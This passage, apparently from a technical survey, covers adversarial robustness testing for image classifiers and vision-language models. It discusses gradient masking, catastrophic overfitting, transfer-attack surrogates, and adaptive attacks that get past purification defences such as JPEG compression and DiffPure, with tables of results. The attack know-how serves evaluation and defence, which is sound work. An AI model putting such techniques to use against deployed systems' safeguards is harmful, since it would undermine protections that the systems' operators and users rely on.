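One pixel value is enough to show the effect. Suppose the budget is 8, and the loss follows straight lines between these points:

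| Change to the pixel value | −8 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The loss slopes upward at the original image, so FGSM raises the value by 8, which leaves the loss lower than before the attack. Taking steps of 2 from the original image doesn't help, because the value keeps alternating between 2 and 0. Starting from a random point below −1, the steps reach −8, where the loss is 4. Such points cover 7/16 of the range, so five random starts would all miss the weakness only about 6% of the time. An attacker could also reach −8 by using a surrogate whose loss rises as the value falls.

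In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found gradient masking in real classifiers. Kurakin and colleagues had earlier trained an Inception v3 model on single-step examples, and it resisted single-step attacks but not iterative ones. They expected it to resist attackers who lacked its weights, because iterative attacks transferred poorly. Tramèr and colleagues tested this with single-step attacks on 10,000 images, using a perturbation budget of 16/256. The table gives the error rates.

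| Victim | Attack uses the victim's own gradient | Attack uses Inception v4's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 69.6% | 43.8% |
| Inception v3, single-step adversarial training | 26.6% | 36.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary training | 50.7% | 38.0% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, single-step adversarial training | 21.4% | 31.0% |

An attacker who has the victim's gradient should do at least as well as one who doesn't. After single-step adversarial training, the attacker without the gradient does better, which is a strong sign of gradient masking.

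Adversarial training had weakened the attack itself. The gradient was larger on average in the adversarially trained Inception v3 than in the ordinary one (0.17 against 0.10), but it pointed in a less useful direction. The cosine similarity between single-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. Images computed on the trained model were also less harmful to other models, giving Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for images computed on the ordinary Inception v3.

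Tramèr and colleagues suggest that testers take a small random step before computing the single gradient, which moves the image away from the sharp bend. For training, they propose *ensemble adversarial training*, which adds adversarial examples computed on other, already trained models, because training the new model can't weaken the gradients of the others. A model trained this way won the first round of the 2017 NIPS defence contest, in which it faced attacks computed without its gradients.

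Other defences can mask gradients too. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine published defences and found that seven relied on misleading or unusable gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly. If a defence includes a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, their attack replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If a defence uses randomness, the attack averages gradients over many runs.

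### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can also work for a while and then fail abruptly. In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained robust models with little compute by using FGSM with a random start. In some runs, accuracy against PGD suddenly collapsed while the model still resisted FGSM, a failure they called *catastrophic overfitting*. Testing only with FGSM would miss this, so the researchers measured accuracy against PGD during training and stopped training when it dropped.

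Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that a random start doesn't reliably prevent the collapse, and concluded that it helps mainly by making the perturbation smaller. The collapse can occur even in a network with a single convolutional layer. To prevent it, they penalize differences between gradients at nearby points during training, which keeps the loss closer to the linear function that FGSM assumes.

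*Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) likewise traces gradient masking to the model overfitting single-step examples. According to *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), the masking sustains itself because FGSM, following a misleading gradient, no longer produces the harmful examples that the model needs to learn from. Both papers report single-step training methods that avoid this problem.

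Two kinds of overfitting can make a fragile model look robust. In catastrophic overfitting, the model fits the attack used in training, which can make the tester's gradient useless. An attack can also overfit its surrogate, producing images that fit the surrogate too closely and transfer badly to the model being tested.

### When a transfer attack fails

A failed transfer attack may show only that the surrogate was a poor choice. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked four undefended classifiers, using a budget of 16/255, ten steps and 500 images that every model classified correctly. The table gives success rates on models other than the surrogate.

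| Attack and surrogate | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on ordinary ResNet-50 | Surrogate | 8.8% | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| OPS on ordinary ResNet-50 | Surrogate | 83.4% | 65.0% | 67.2% |
| OPS on ordinary ConvNeXt-B | 97.2% | Surrogate | 92.8% | 96.6% |
| PGD on adversarially trained Swin-B | 79.0% | 68.0% | 71.4% | 95.6% |

A tester who ran only the attack in the top row would conclude that ViT-B withstands 97% of adversarial examples, but it withstands only 29% when PGD uses a different surrogate.

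Wang, Zheng and colleagues also warn that an attack with a budget as large as 16/255 might succeed by damaging the picture rather than by exploiting a weakness that the models share. They therefore recommend a budget of 4/255, which lowers OPS's average success rate for attacks generated on ResNet-50 from 71.9% to 14.3%. But PGD succeeded only 6.2% of the time with the larger budget, so a large change to the pixels isn't enough alone. A smaller budget also makes a real weakness harder to exploit. Testing the models with random noise of the same strength would be a better check for image damage.

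Surrogate choice also matters for defended victims. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran nine attacks on 163 victim models in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They took all their defended models from RobustBench, a public benchmark of defended classifiers. The table shows the average increase in the victims' error rates across the nine attacks, in percentage points.

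| Victims | Undefended surrogates | Defended surrogate of median robustness |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.4 | 20.9 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.2 | 8.2 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 4.2 |

Attacks usually work better when the surrogate and victim are both defended or both undefended. On defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack added 4.6 points when it used an undefended surrogate and 17.2 points when it used a defended one. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that tests limited to undefended surrogates have seriously understated the danger to defended models.

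### Do robust models make better surrogates?

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, report that adversarially trained models are better surrogates than ordinary ones for attacking both ordinary and adversarially trained models. They used four small architectures to alter 2,000 ImageNet pictures and tested the pictures on eight larger architectures, using an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each architecture. Lower accuracy for the larger models on the altered pictures means better transfer.

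| Surrogates | Accuracy of ordinary victims | Accuracy of adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training shifts a model's attention from fine textures to the shapes of objects. Because other models also rely on those shapes, a perturbation that disrupts the shapes should transfer to those models. The evidence is mostly pictures showing which pixels influenced the models.

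They also conclude that adversarially trained models are especially vulnerable to each other, since 13.2% is the lowest figure in the table. That comparison is unfair because adversarially trained models start with lower accuracy. Across all 36 architectures, they classified only 50% to 72% of unaltered images correctly. Comparing surrogates within a column avoids this problem.

By contrast, Fenaux and colleagues found no correlation between a surrogate's robustness and transfer. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy against AutoAttack, a strong attack that uses the model's own gradients, and chose one at random from each tenth of the ranking. They used these ten as surrogates to attack the other defended models. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation was between −0.5 and 0.5.

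This doesn't contradict the advantage of defended surrogates over undefended ones, because all ten surrogates were defended. Having some defence could matter a great deal even if further robustness adds little. Ten surrogates are also too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Even with no true relationship, a coefficient beyond 0.5 in either direction would occur about one time in seven.

The real disagreement is about undefended victims. Adversarially trained surrogates worked better on them for Awad and colleagues but much worse for Fenaux and colleagues. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

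| | Awad and colleagues | Fenaux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attack budget | 16/255 | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet |
| Defended surrogates | Adversarially trained with a budget of 2/255 | Published defences, three per dataset |
| Attacks | One, called MIG | Nine |

The budget is probably the most important difference, although neither group tested this. Awad and colleagues attacked with eight times the budget that their surrogates had been trained to resist, while Fenaux and colleagues used the budgets at which RobustBench tests its models. At a small budget, a robust surrogate may yield no strong perturbation to transfer. With a budget of 4/255, Wang, Zheng and colleagues fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 32.2% of the time using its own gradients, and the same images fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 5.6% of the time. At 16/255, their adversarially trained Swin-B was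 a very good surrogate for ordinary models. This comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the architecture changed along with the budget.

The mild training may also matter, because a model trained with a budget of 2/255 may still resemble ordinary models closely enough for its perturbations to fool them. The result for LGV, one of the nine attacks, is weak evidence for this. LGV continues to train the surrogate before attacking, which Fenaux and colleagues think may erase some of the surrogate's robustness. Starting from a defended CIFAR-10 surrogate of median robustness, LGV raised the error rate of undefended models to 91.9%, compared with an average of 26.8% for all nine attacks.

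Both groups agree that defended surrogates work better on defended victims, and something similar happens in vision-language models. Wang, Zheng and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 different image encoders and attacked its answers to questions about pictures. With a budget of 4/255, images computed using the ordinary CLIP encoder fooled the versions with robust encoders at most 0.6% of the time. FARE and SimCLIP are both robust versions of CLIP. Images computed using FARE fooled the SimCLIP version 11.6% of the time, almost as often as images computed using SimCLIP's own gradients (12.8%). The versions shared a language model, which may have helped the images transfer.

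Even if attackers benefit from matching a model's defence, hiding whether the model is defended offers little protection. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to estimate how much an attacker gains from knowing whether the victim is defended. The gain was zero in 7 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, and between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points in the other 11.

### Do the perturbations survive processing?

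Images often go through compression or resizing before they reach a model, and some defences add processing specifically to remove perturbations.

Adding Gaussian noise to Chain of Attack images can move UniDiffuser's captions back towards the original. In the carp-and-kite example, the caption mentioned the fish again when Xie and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.025. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that is about 6 levels out of 255, not far below the attack's budget of 8.

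In the other published example, the caption recovered less completely. The original image showed a small bird on a wooden surface, and the target was a young man on a skateboard by a brick wall. Under the strongest noise (standard deviation 0.05), UniDiffuser described a squirrel hanging from a brick wall, which returned to an animal but kept the target's wall. For this test, Xie and colleagues show only two images and one victim model, without success rates or captions for unaltered images with the same noise.

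Wang, Luo and colleagues tested four defences on 1,000 images and six victim models: 4-bit colour reduction, JPEG compression, the diffusion-based DiffPure, and ComDefend, which compresses the image with a neural network. The table gives the average share of images that still produced the target answer.

| Attack | No defence | Bit reduction | JPEG | ComDefend | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
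| SGHA-Attack | 91% | 71% | 35% | 25% | 16% |
| Chain of Attack | 61% | 43% | 18% | 13% | 11% |
| MF-ii | 66% | 38% | 16% | 10% | 6% |

The effect of each defense varied widely between victim models, which the averages don't show. JPEG compression lowered SGHA-Attack's success rate from 89.4% to 77.1% on UniDiffuser, but from 94.7% to 27.4% on BLIP-2. DiffPure lowered the success rate to 27.2% on UniDiffuser and 3.8% on LLaVA-NeXT.

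Bit reduction preserves a change of 8 levels on average, even though it leaves only 16 possible values, about 17 levels apart. If the original values are spread evenly, the change crosses a rounding boundary about 8 times in 17, and each crossing moves the stored value by 17, so the average change is still 8. Rounding makes the perturbation much noisier, which is probably why some attacks fail.

A defense that stops an attack from producing its target answer doesn't always restore the correct one. After DiffPure, Chain of Attack images still fooled UniDiffuser 83.4% of the time, although only 20.3% produced the target answer. DiffPure itself may have caused some of those wrong answers, but the published results don't include unaltered images processed the same way, which would be needed to check.

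The attacker in these tests did not account for the defence. Wang, Luo and colleagues call the tests "defense-aware", but they describe no change to the attack that would help it survive processing. The results therefore show how well ordinary perturbations survive, and an attacker who plans for the defence may do much better.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured how much an attacker can gain by planning for the defence. They put various purification methods in front of an ordinary ResNet-50 and ran untargeted attacks with a budget of 4/255. The simple attack ignored purification. The adaptive attack ran PGD through both the classifier and a fast substitute purifier, averaging each gradient over five random runs. The attacker had the classifier's weights but didn't use the actual purifier.

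| Defence | Errors on unaltered images | Success when the attack ignores the defence | Success when it uses a substitute purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 10.6% | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| Average of eight defences | 7.3% | 16.5% | 79.5% |

The simple attack did little more harm to the DiffPure system than the purifier did by itself, so testing with that attack alone would have made DiffPure look excellent. The adaptive attack took 2.3 minutes per image, which makes it practical to run on a few hundred images.

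An attack that accounts for purification can still fail if its substitute for the defence doesn't resemble the real one. With a simple averaging filter as the substitute, the adaptive attack succeeded only 7.4% of the time against DiffPure.

### Which tests to combine

Each weakness in testing calls for a different check:

| Test | Problem it can expose |
|---|---|
| PGD with the model's own gradients, several random starts and enough steps for the loss to level off | Robustness to single-step attacks only |
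| The same attack with a very large budget | Misleading gradients, if the model still resists |
| Transfer from several surrogates, both ordinary and adversarially trained | Gradient masking, or an unsuitable surrogate |
| An attack on the whole system, including any purifier | A defence that works only when the attacker ignores it |
| Unaltered images and random noise, with the same processing | Errors that the attack didn't cause |

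A model should count as robust on an image only if no attack tested fools it on that image. Suppose one attack fools a model on images 1 to 30 out of 100, and another fools it on images 21 to 50. Each attack succeeds on 30% of the images, but at least 50% of the images are vulnerable.

A tester without access to a model's weights can't run the white-box tests. A successful transfer attack still proves that the model is vulnerable on at least those images, but the tester can't conclude that it is robust if transfer attacks fail. Even a tester with full access can't rule out a stronger attack by running a finite set of them. Some defences guarantee mathematically that no perturbation within a stated limit will change the model's answer, but Fenaux and colleagues note that these defences often need too much computation to be practical.
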